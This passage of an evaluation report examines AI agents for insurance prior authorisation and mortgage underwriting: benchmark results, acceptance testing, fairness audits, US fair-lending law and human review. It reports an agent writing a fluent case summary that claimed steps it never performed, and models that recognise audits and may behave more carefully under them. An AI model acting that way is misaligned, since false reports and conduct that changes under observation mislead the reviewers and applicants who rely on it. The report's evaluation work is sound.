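| Fault in the test system | The software crashed for reasons outside the agent's control | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented facts | The agent recorded something that its evidence contradicted or did not support | 0.8% | 0% |

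Invented facts, the error people most often associate with language models, were rare, but the definition was narrow and some of the other failures would mislead a reviewer just as much. In one insurer-side case about cataract surgery, the agent wrote a fluent account of the routing, the nurse's review and the physician's sign-off without using any tools. Nothing had happened in the insurer's systems, but anyone who read only the summary would have thought the case was nearly finished.

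Agents also opened, on average, only 29.3% of the policy documents that the correct path relied on. On the insurer's side, removing the part of the handbook that explains the insurer's procedures lowered the score of an agent using GPT-5.5 from 32.0% to 17.3%. Adding worked examples of successful cases did not consistently improve performance.

### Two agents on one case, and 25 cases in one session

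In practice, a clinic and an insurer have to finish the same case. Chen and colleagues ran 23 of the clinic's cases with an agent on each side, both using GPT-5.5. The clinic's agent had passed 30.4% of these cases when it worked alone, but with two agents and checks on both sides, the pass rate was 0%. Most of the cases stalled before the insurer's agent had completed the physician's decision. Five cases required a peer-to-peer call, which neither agent requested.

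The fall to zero could be partly bad luck. The same agent passed 32.0% of the separate insurer-side cases, and 30.4% of 32.0% is about 10%, so only about two passes in 23 cases would be expected. Even so, an insurer that tests its agent only on tidy requests will overestimate how well it handles requests that another agent has prepared.

In another test, an agent was given all 25 cases of one kind in a single session. On the insurer's side, the GPT-5.5 agent's score fell from 32.0% to 2.7%, and the Claude Opus 4.7 agent's fell from 17.3% to 1.3%. On the clinic's side, both agents scored 8.0% without submitting a single request. This was possible because in five of the 25 cases the clinic was supposed to gather more evidence before submitting anything.

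Lost memory can't be the whole explanation for why the agents finished so few cases. The GPT-5.5 agent's software had to condense earlier material, but the Opus 4.7 agent had room for the entire session and finished about as few. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at the same time. The agents moved around the queue, saved partial work and rarely finished a case. A deployer can probably avoid much of this by starting a fresh session for every case, but it has to check that the vendor's software does so.

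### Questions about a borrower's bank statements

MortarBench, which Toles and colleagues published in June 2026, tests a much smaller unit of work. Its 188 cases consist of 47 questions, each asked about four synthetic files. Most answers are a yes or no, a list of transactions or a list of accounts. The main measure, F1, gives partial credit for lists by combining the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model listed.

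Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best baseline F1, at 80.8%, and answered 77.1% of questions exactly right. At that accuracy, if a loan file raised five such questions and errors were independent, all five answers would be right only about 27% of the time.

When asked to list transactions, Gemini included at least one wrong transaction in 36.7% of its answers and never left out a correct one. For the borrower, an extra entry on a list of unexplained deposits means another letter to write and perhaps a later closing date. Toles and colleagues read the reasoning behind 36 of the wrong answers. In 12, the model had misclassified a transaction, for example by treating a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. In ten, it had failed to match amounts, as when it accepted rent payments that exceeded the total on the application form. Eight came from gaps in its knowledge of lending, such as treating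 every wire transfer as international, and four from misreading the terms of the question. The models also tended to label deposits from people with non-English names as foreign, which the next section discusses.

To reduce the extra transactions, Toles and colleagues had each model list every plausible transaction, state its assumptions and rate its confidence in each item from 1 to 5. They then kept only the items rated 5. Gemini's F1 rose to 83.6%. The share of its list answers with a wrong item fell to 29.3%, and the share with a missing item rose from zero to 3.3%. Six of the seven models improved, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got worse. The threshold may not account for all of the improvement, because the new prompt also told the models to think out loud, which the original prompt had forbidden.

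A rating of 5 was supposed to mean that including the transaction required no assumptions, yet nearly three in ten of Gemini's lists contained a wrong item with that rating. This is a problem for any rule that lets an agent act alone when it reports high confidence. The ratings are still useful for deciding which answers a person should look at first.

### Why running the agent again is a weak check

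A deployer might run the agent several times on each case and trust the result if the runs agree. This works well against random errors, but many of the errors in both benchmarks are not random.

If every attempt in χ-Bench had an independent 28% chance of success, an agent would pass all three attempts on about 2% of tasks. The best agent did so on 18.7%, which suggests its successes were concentrated in the same tasks. This pattern is clearer in its insurer-side results, where it passed ten of the 25 cases in all three attempts, one case once, and the other 14 never. Comparing its runs could expose some of those 14 failures if the runs went wrong in different ways, but none of the runs would be correct. Reruns would help more with a less consistent agent, such as the GPT-5.5 agent, which passed three insurer-side cases every time, nine sometimes, and 13 never.

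MortarBench supports the same conclusion with a different comparison. For each question and expected answer, Toles and colleagues made two versions of the documents. When Gemini got the first version wrong, it got the second wrong 76.0% of the time, against 7.1% when it had got the first one right. That ratio, 10.7, was the highest of the seven models, and the lowest was 3.0. Since the documents differed, the errors seem to come from how the model understands the question. An agent with a mistaken idea of what counts as a large deposit will apply it to one borrower after another. Human underwriters also have bad habits, but these differ from person to person, so a lender that replaces 50 underwriters with one agent exposes every applicant to the same bad habits.

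A deployer should therefore treat the gap between pass@1 and pass^3 only as a measure of consistency. A large gap means that an agent is erratic, but an agent with a small gap may still make the same mistakes every time.

### Adding a critic

Another option is to have a second agent challenge the first one's work. Roy and Singh (2026) tested this in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, using 500 cases in which an insurer had to decide whether to cover a business. The first agent drafted a recommendation. The second agent, prompted to act as a sceptical internal reviewer, compared every stated fact with the submission and the insurer's guidelines. The first agent could then revise its recommendation once before a person made the decision.

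With the critic, the recommendation matched the experts' decision in 96% of cases, up from 92%. The share of cases containing unsupported claims fell from 11.3% to 3.8%, and the agent would have wrongly covered five risky businesses, down from 18. The median time per case rose from 15 to 20 minutes, compared with 120 for a person working alone. The critic caught 87% of real problems and had a false-positive rate of 12%.

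These results suggest that a critic is better than a plain rerun, probably because it does a different task. Checking a claim about a burglar alarm against the submission is easier than deciding whether to insure the building. But the agent and the critic both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may share misunderstandings of the kind found in MortarBench. Two different models might share fewer, but this experiment did not test that.

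The 96% and χ-Bench's 28.0% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that insuring businesses is easy. Roy and Singh scored the recommendations of a system that could only read data, whereas an agent in χ-Bench had to complete the case and leave the right records. An insurer can learn something from a score like Roy and Singh's if it wants an agent to draft advice for staff, but it needs a score like χ-Bench's if the agent will issue approvals.

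### Objections to the tests

χ-Bench is small. The 95% confidence interval around its best score runs from about 20% to 37%, and each side of the authorisation process has only 25 cases. Small differences between agents therefore mean little. The whole interval is still far below anything that a deployer could accept for unsupervised work.

Some of the cases may also be unfair. Every configuration failed the same 17 of the 75 tasks, even with 90 attempts at each task. Nine of these were new requests from a clinic, in which the grader required a particular bundle of documents that no agent produced. The agents may all share a weakness, or the answer key may be too strict. Chen and colleagues had clinicians check the cases, which makes simple mistakes in the key less likely but doesn't rule them out.

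Claude Opus 4.7 graded agents that ran on Claude models, and may have favoured them. When GLM-5.2, another company's model, regraded three of the configurations, the leading agent, which ran on Claude, fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while the GPT-5.5 agent stayed at 20.9%. Most runs failed under both judges, and a healthcare worker who reviewed nine runs agreed with the original judge on eight.

Automatic checks can go wrong too. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested their own grading system on deliberately corrupted records. The system caught all 26 in one set but only 25 of 39 in an externally generated set. Simple log checks caught four of those 39.

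Neither χ-Bench nor Roy and Singh's study has a reliable human baseline. One healthcare worker attempted 15 of the χ-Bench tasks and completed 13, including four of the five on the insurer's side. With so few attempts, that worker's true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The result shows that the tasks are feasible, but not how often an ordinary nurse would pass. Roy and Singh's human score is even less informative, because the experts' decisions served as the answer key and the score is therefore 100% by definition.

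Both benchmarks also come from interested parties. The company Tidalwave helped write and fund MortarBench. The AI company behind χ-Bench claimed in its announcement, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026), that the best agent fails about seven in ten "real clinical cases". The workflows are realistic, but every patient in them is synthetic.

### How much newer models have improved

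The most serious objection is that these scores describe models from the first half of 2026, and agents have improved since. Claude Opus 4.8 has set a new record on χ-Bench, according to backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes further gains over Opus 4.8 in computer use and long-horizon office work.

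In newer runs of HealthAdminBench by Anthropic, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 each completed 51.9% of whole tasks, compared with the original best of 36.3%. Anthropic warns that its set-up differed too much for a direct comparison, and set-up greatly affects scores. Steel.dev notes that Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% when it worked from screenshots alone and 51.9% when it could read the structure of each page. Prompts written for the specific task pushed some agents above 90%. A deployer with a narrow range of cases might get much better results than the headline scores if it can write equally precise instructions.

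Signal65 found that Claude Fable 5.1 failed seven of every 100 general office workflows, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each failed 14. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also led Terminal-Bench 3.0, another test of business workflows, but completed only 43.5% of its tasks. Agents on sale in December 2026 are therefore very likely to beat 28.0% on authorisation cases. These results don't show by how much, and success rates vary too widely across kinds of office work to support a guess.

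The closest recent evidence was published in October by Kadu and colleagues. In their simulation, agents had to approve insurance claims, and the policy's reimbursement limit changed after the agent had read it. The correct payment was the claim minus the deductible, up to the current limit. Opus 5 checked the policy again without a reminder and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got only one right, but nine when the screen showed the current policy at the point of approval. With the same help, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from none to five. The samples are small, and the improvement for Sonnet 5 was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for all the tests they had run.

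Opus 5 did far worse on a very similar problem. When the location of a clinic appointment changed partway through a booking, it succeeded in none of 16 cases. A reminder to check the original record raised that to two, and displaying the new location raised it to 15. One likely reason is that the claims instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, while the booking instructions included no similar hint. An insurer can't assume that an agent that is careful with claims will be equally careful with authorisations.

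### An acceptance test

The deployer therefore has to run its own test on the kinds of cases it handles, with the exact combination of model, tools and instructions it plans to use. For example, an insurer that wants its agent to approve knee scans costing up to $2,000 without a nurse has to test that agent on requests for such scans.

Testing should begin with held-out cases, which neither the vendor nor the agent has seen. Public benchmarks such as χ-Bench are unsuitable because anyone can download the tasks, and a vendor may have tuned its agent on them. The insurer's own past requests are better, but some of the old decisions were wrong, so they are not a reliable answer key. Two clinicians could decide each request again without seeing the agent's answer, and a third could settle their disagreements.

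Past files also contain only the evidence that a nurse chose to gather, and an agent may ask for something else. The insurer can simulate the doctor's office, as Chen and colleagues did, or let the agent work on new requests alongside staff, without the power to send or decide anything. The second method is more realistic but can't show how a doctor's office would have answered the questions the agent wasn't allowed to send.

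The insurer should choose the mix of cases as carefully as the number. A random sample of scan requests may be mostly easy approvals, so the insurer should deliberately include requests that fall short of the criteria and others with a page missing, and should change the policy partway through some of them. The test should include a queue if the agent will have one when it goes live. Graders should record a wrong denial, a wrong approval and an abandoned case separately from a missing citation, because a single pass rate counts them all as the same failure.

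Running each case three times is enough to reveal an erratic agent, but it doesn't triple the sample. An agent that misunderstands one criterion will fail the same case all three times, so 100 cases run three times each give a much less precise estimate of the error rate than 300 different cases.

The number of test cases needed depends on the error rate the insurer can tolerate. If an agent's true error rate were 1%, the chance of it making no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An insurer that sees no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. At 1,000 requests a day, a 1% rate means ten errors a day. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. If the agent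 makes three errors in 300 cases, its true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

The same arithmetic applies within each group of cases. If only 30 of the 300 requests have a page missing and the agent handles all 30 correctly, its error rate on such requests could still be nearly 10%. An insurer that cares about those patients has to test more such requests or keep a nurse involved in handling them.

The insurer should set the pass mark before it sees any results, because a disappointing score is easy to explain away afterwards. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, tools or instructions. If the vendor has used the failed cases to repair the agent, the insurer should retest with new cases, because the old ones no longer test how the agent handles a request it has never seen.

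## Testing for unfair treatment

An agent can pass its acceptance test and still make errors far more often for one group of applicants than for another, because the overall error rate can be low even when the rate among a few hundred people is high. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with synthetic or historical files. The only enforcement case below, against a student lender, concerned a scoring model rather than an agent.

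### Two kinds of discrimination

US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when a lender refuses a Black applicant but would have approved a white applicant with the same file. Disparate impact can arise when a lender applies the same rule to everyone, such as requiring two years in the current job. A lender whose rule excludes one group more often than others is liable if it has no good business reason for the rule, or if another rule would have served the same purpose with less harm.

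An agent reads names on bank statements, letters and medical notes, and these may affect its decisions. It also reads proxies, which are facts that tend to go with membership of a group, such as a postcode, a college or a money-transfer service. Even if a developer deletes race from the application form, they can't remove every proxy from 60 days of transactions.

An agent can treat a group unfairly by asking it for more paperwork or by closing its files sooner. For example, it might write three times to one doctor's office for missing notes but close another office's request after a single unanswered message. Approval rates can miss both kinds of unfairness, because a borrower who gets the loan three weeks late still counts as approved, and one who gives up and withdraws doesn't count as refused.

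### What an approval ratio proves

Suppose a lender approves 45% of applicants from one group and 60% from another. The approval ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign that a hiring practice needs a closer look, and auditors often apply this "four-fifths" benchmark to credit decisions.

A ratio of 0.75 between two groups' approval rates can arise without discrimination. For example, a lender might approve nine of 20 applicants from one group and 12 of 20 from the other. Even if the lender treated the groups identically, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more approvals about four times in ten. With 2,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, chance is an implausible explanation, but differences in income or debt may still explain the gap.

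A ratio above 0.80 doesn't prove that a lender treats applicants fairly either. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that in 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for the most common kind of home-purchase loan. If the lenders approved everyone else, the ratio of approval rates was 83.4 ÷ 94.2, or 0.89, which is well above the benchmark even though lenders denied Black applicants nearly three times as often. The benchmark can miss large differences in denial rates when most applications are approved, as they usually are in prior authorisation.

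Researchers use other measures too. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, relied on two of the standard ones:

- Statistical parity requires equal approval rates: P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B).
- Equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who would repay: P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B).

The same decisions can fail a test that compares overall approval rates but pass one that compares approval rates among people who would repay. For example, 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay and the lender approves 45 of them, while 80 of 100 in group B would repay and it approves 60 of them. If it approves no one else, group A's approval rate is 0.75 times group B's, but the lender has approved three-quarters of the people who would repay in each group. In practice, the lender can't check whether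 the people it refused would have repaid. An insurer can check its refusals more easily because clinicians can reread the requests and decide which ones met the criteria.

Neither measure shows whether the decisions are good. Azime and colleagues included one baseline that approved everyone and another that refused everyone, and both scored perfectly on fairness.

### Changing a name or a neighbourhood

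The usual experiment changes one cue in a file and keeps everything else the same. Toles and colleagues added a deposit to a synthetic bank statement, varied only the sender's name, and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Nothing else in the description indicated where the money came from. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names.

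The script accounted for part of this. The models labelled names written in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese characters as foreign 92.4% of the time, but only 52.9% when the researchers spelled them in Latin letters. They labelled Spanish and French names as foreign 46.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 never labelled an English personal name as foreign.

Although the label is not a refusal, a loan officer who sees it will probably ask for an explanation, so a borrower whose aunt sends money under an Arabic name gets more paperwork than one whose aunt is called Smith. The question invited guesses, since it asked what *could* be foreign. The confidence filter that Toles and colleagues built to improve accuracy also narrowed the gap for personal names, from 58.3 percentage points to 33.1. With GPT-5.5, it removed the gap.

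Payment services had a less consistent effect. Toles and colleagues asked six questions that had nothing to do with foreign money, and compared ordinary non-US payment services with informal transfer systems such as *hawala*, which many migrant workers use. Gemini included the informal transfers in its answers 23.2 percentage points more often than the ordinary services, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 included them 7.1 points less often.

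Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a neighbourhood's racial or ethnic makeup affects models' mortgage decisions. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and matched each with a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region with a similar income level. Four small open models decided each application twice, once with the original area and once with the matched white area, while the borrower's finances stayed the same. Three of the four refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications with the original area and 34.0% with the white area, an approval ratio of 0.69.

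The fourth model, Mistral 7B, would have passed an audit of approval rates. It refused both versions almost equally often, but in Hispanic areas of New York it gave an average of 3.47 reasons per refusal, against 2.56 for the white-area version. It also gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals there, against 7.7% for the white-area version, which is a problem because "Other" gives borrowers nothing specific to fix, such as a debt to pay down.

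Telling the models to be fair did not reliably narrow the gap. An instruction to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6 but slightly widened Qwen's. Telling Llama 3.1 to act as a fair-lending examiner widened its gap to 14.1 points.

These numbers probably overstate the disparity a careful lender would see. The prompt stated the minority share of the area's population, which a lender has no reason to do, and left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. The models were also much smaller than those a large lender would use. But removing the minority share from the prompt may not be enough with an agent, which can look up an address and find that figure itself.

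The layout of an applicant's file may affect how fairly a model treats men and women. Azime and colleagues gave ten open models loan data from Ghana, Germany and the US in several formats, from bare lists of fields to sentences such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". Both accuracy and the gaps between men and women changed with the format. When the researchers added eight worked examples to the prompt, the gap in equality of opportunity exceeded 0.10 for some formats on the Ghanaian data.

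It is hard to know how much of this was real. The Ghanaian data had only 614 records, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing. On the German data, random guesses produced a gap of 0.38, more than twice that of any language model in the same comparison. A lender that changes how it feeds data to an agent should still repeat its fairness test.

### Telling bias from chance

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some difference between groups will appear even if the model ignores group membership. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) shows how easily an auditor can misread that difference, and an earlier draft of the paper contained the same mistake.

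Each synthetic profile was scored under six names, typical of white, Black and Hispanic men and women. The spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs on an identical file, which looked like substantial bias.

But the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is normally wider than the gap between two scores, even without bias. If scores vary from run to run with standard deviation σ and follow a normal distribution, two runs differ by 1.128σ on average, while six runs spread over 2.534σ, which is 2.25 times as much. With σ at 4 points on a 100-point scale, those averages are about 4.5 and 10.1 points. Chance therefore accounts for almost all of the original ratio of 2.4.

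The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model randomly refuses a given file 10% of the time, two runs give different decisions 18% of the time. With six runs, the decisions are not all the same 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

The correction is to compare the spread across six names with the spread across six runs on an identical file. This reduced the number of sets of results above the noise from 32 of 40 to ten, mostly from a model that barely varied between runs. Morla and colleagues also shuffled the name labels within each profile thousands of times and counted how often the shuffled data showed differences between groups as large as the real ones. This second test can detect a small bias that always runs in the same direction.

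One study ran four models through 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. After adjustment for the number of tests, only four of 34 results showed a consistent difference between groups. All four were in hiring, where white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. None were in lending, but the lending test on the study's main model would have detected a large effect about nine times in ten and a moderate one less than half the time. That model also approved 93.8% of the borderline loan applications, which left little room for a name to change the outcome.

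Despite the benchmark's name, none of its conditions runs a multi-step agent, because each decision is a single call to a model. In one condition the model could ask for another piece of information, and it did so about equally often for every group, but it never received any and had to decide anyway. A real agent could go on to read the information it requested, misjudge it and ask for more.

Other researchers have also found little bias when they change names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests on hiring, lending and triage to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference. They had planted artificial disparities to confirm that the method could detect them. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

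Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit. This is a reason to distrust such results, because a model that recognises an audit may answer more carefully than it would in real use. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) similarly argues that matched files differing only in a name tend to produce the even-handed answers that developers trained for, while less obvious prompts can reveal bias. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Gemma 3 12B treated mortgage applicants with Black and white names equally, but its internal activity still distinguished the two groups. When the researchers artificially strengthened that internal signal, the decisions changed.

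Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant bias on loans when Morla and colleagues changed the applicant's name, but it had the largest gap of any model, 20 points, when Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood. The second study was far larger, so it could detect smaller effects, but a 20-point gap is not small. A lender that tests only names could miss larger gaps linked to proxies such as neighbourhood.

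### Several agents and whole files

Some vendors divide a credit file among several agents or have them debate it. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 such systems, each with three different models that discussed a case for up to five rounds. The systems predicted whether a German borrower was a bad risk and whether a person earned over $50,000. The researchers measured bias as the difference in accuracy between predictions for men and predictions for women.

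In one system, the three models had gaps of 0.108, 0.109 and 0.115 when they worked alone on the income task. Together they had a gap of 0.133 or 0.136, depending on how they shared their answers. Another trio had a smaller gap together than any of its members had alone. Across all the systems, discussion usually reduced the gap slightly, but in the worst 5% of comparisons the gap grew by at least 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data.

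A lender therefore can't approve three models separately and assume that the combination is fair. But the individual examples are weaker evidence than they look. The income test covered 488 people, so a rise from 0.115 to 0.136 could be due to ten of them.

Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *MASCA*, built a system closer to a lending team, with separate agents for the borrower's data, risks, potential rewards and final decision. Changing the applicant from male to female altered the outcome in 14 of 115 cases, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The system was right only 60% of the time at best, which is too inaccurate for any lender to use.

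None of these experiments covers prior authorisation. The closest field they cover is triage, but a clinician who reviewed AgentFairBench's triage cases objected that triage sets priorities and does not turn patients away. None of the researchers measured how long an agent keeps pursuing a file.

A deployer can test for unfair treatment itself by building matched files that differ in one cue at a time, either the applicant's name, the name of a person sending money, or the address. The agent would then work each case from start to finish, with a simulated borrower or doctor's office that always gives the same answers. Testers would record the outcome, how many documents the agent requested, how many reminders it sent, how long the file stayed open and whether the agent closed it as incomplete. They would also run identical files repeatedly to see how much of the difference is noise.

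Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles, with three runs per name on each profile, to detect a moderate effect. With six names, that makes 648 runs. The runs would cost about $4,200 at $6.47 a case, the average for the most successful agent in Chen and colleagues' simulation. Results may vary more for whole cases than for single answers, so a lender might need several times as many runs, but even that would cost little compared with a lawsuit.

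### US credit law since the 2026 rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits treating credit applicants differently because of race, sex, age and other characteristics. The dispute is over disparate impact. Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised it for decades as the "effects test". In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact wherever they could, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing it from Regulation B.

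The CFPB published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau now holds, for the first time, that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau adopted its proposal although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau's examiners had already stopped looking for disparate impact and were seeking direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

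Courts may not accept the bureau's reading. One lawsuit against the rule is pending in the District of Columbia, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

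Even if the rule survives, lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes. For personal and student loans, that liability now depends largely on the borrower's state.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, over its underwriting models. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the office alleged that the company had failed to reduce the risk that its models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. According to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*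 (2025), Earnest also used "knockout rules" that rejected some people at an early stage, including one based on immigration status.

National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* reports that the state objected to Earnest's results and also alleged that the company had not checked its models for discriminatory effects or properly overseen staff who overrode them. Earnest agreed to change its practices and report regularly on its compliance. The case was settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. An agent that closes files early would work much like an unwritten knockout rule.

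New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact regulation in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. According to the association, state officials have said that the regulation's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. No judge had ruled when Romero (2026) reported the case in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

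### Colorado's rules for insurers

Colorado's 2021 statute SB 21-169 prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. The statute defines unfair discrimination partly by results, so a practice can be unlawful if it hurts a protected group more than its connection to the insurer's legitimate purpose can explain. It covers utilisation management as well as pricing and underwriting.

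The state's insurance division writes the detailed rules for each type of insurance. Since 2023 it has required life insurers to have a documented system for governing these models, and in October 2025 it extended that requirement to health insurers. A 2023 draft rule would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then investigate any statistically significant gap in approval rates of five percentage points or more. That test would flag the national mortgage gap, which is almost 11 points but passes the four-fifths benchmark.

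An authorisation agent may still fall outside the statute. If it reads only the patient's chart and the insurer's policy, the insurer can argue that the agent uses no outside consumer data. The new version of Colorado's broader AI Act won't fill that gap, because it no longer requires impact assessments.

### Must a deployer look for a fairer alternative?

Supporters of the CFPB rule argue that Congress prohibited discrimination and said nothing about unequal results. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) says regulators had interpreted the statute too broadly, using theories that did not require proof of what caused unequal results. The Mortgage Bankers Association adds that lenders ordinarily use income and credit history in underwriting. It argues that if any unequal result can lead to a lawsuit, the safest course for a lender is to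 consider race, which federal law forbids.

Opponents reply that discrimination persists, "sometimes in new and disguised ways", as Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center put it when the centre helped to bring the Boston lawsuit. Agents strengthen this argument. A regulator can look for direct evidence of intent in a manager's e-mails, but an agent has no motive to uncover, and the staff who deployed it may not know that it treats some neighbourhoods worse. A law that bans only intentional discrimination could leave nobody responsible for this unequal treatment.

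The dispute is sharpest over who must prove whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. In a typical federal case, the challenger shows that a practice harms one group more than others, the lender shows a business need for it, and the challenger must then identify another practice that would meet the need with less harm. According to the association's lawsuit, New Jersey makes housing and mortgage businesses prove that no such alternative existed. Lenders reasonably object that this is hard to prove, because there is always another version of a model to test.

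However, the lender or its vendor can search for a fairer version far more easily than an applicant can, because it has the files and the model and can rerun the model on them overnight with a different format or threshold. A fairer version doesn't have to be less accurate, since Toles and colleagues' confidence filter improved both fairness and accuracy for most models. Requiring a reasonable, documented search seems fairer than requiring proof that no alternative exists or not requiring a search at all.

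Searching for a version of the agent with a smaller gap between groups carries a legal risk, but a manageable one. Comparing versions by their effects on groups is different from giving the agent an applicant's race, though courts have not settled how far a lender may go. The search also carries a statistical risk, which is easier to overlook. If a lender tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap is probably small partly by chance, so the lender has to measure it again on new files before relying on that version.

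## Setting up human review that can change the outcome

Tests before launch can't catch every error, so a deployer usually also needs a person to review the agent's decisions before they reach the applicant. For health-insurance denials, many of the laws described above require one. Whether this review protects applicants depends on how the deployer sets up the reviewer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to list four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough information to know when to do so, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly.

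The real-world evidence in this section involves simpler software or no AI, and the experiments used tasks that took minutes. None of this evidence comes from reviewers checking a case that an agent had worked on for days.

### Denials signed in batches

The best-known dispute over whether doctors really review denials involves the US insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

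Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis code on each bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test necessary. If the codes didn't match, a company doctor denied the claim on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors never saw the patient's records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Every month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they cleared these cases.

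Many states already required a company doctor to review such denials, and a doctor did sign them. But if the reporting is right, those doctors lacked the information to disagree, and the scorecard gave them a reason to hurry. They were also unlikely to hear about their mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. When one patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, did appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after his $350 vitamin D test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary.

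Cigna (2023) called the reporting a misrepresentation and said that the software only matches codes and uses no AI. In a longer reply, Cigna said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it pays 94% of these claims automatically. It said that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment, that patients who use in-network doctors usually owe nothing extra, and that its own doctors have no incentive to deny claims. These doctors review each mismatched claim individually and receive no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

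Cigna's reply is fair about the stakes, since an unpaid blood test does less harm than a refused operation. Its account of the review is less convincing, because individual review is hard to reconcile with 1.2 seconds per claim, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. The 94% figure also does not measure whether the other 6% of decisions were right. Patients later sued the company over the process.

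PxDx was a rule engine that flagged code mismatches, which a doctor can understand in a moment. An agent would give the same doctor a page of fluent reasons for each denial. She might slow down to read them, or sign just as quickly and feel more comfortable doing so.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Experts can lose much of their accuracy when software gives them a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

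Few deployers would use a system that was wrong 30% of the time, so these numbers don't apply directly to practice. But an agent that performs well in its first month could build trust the same way those first ten suggestions did.

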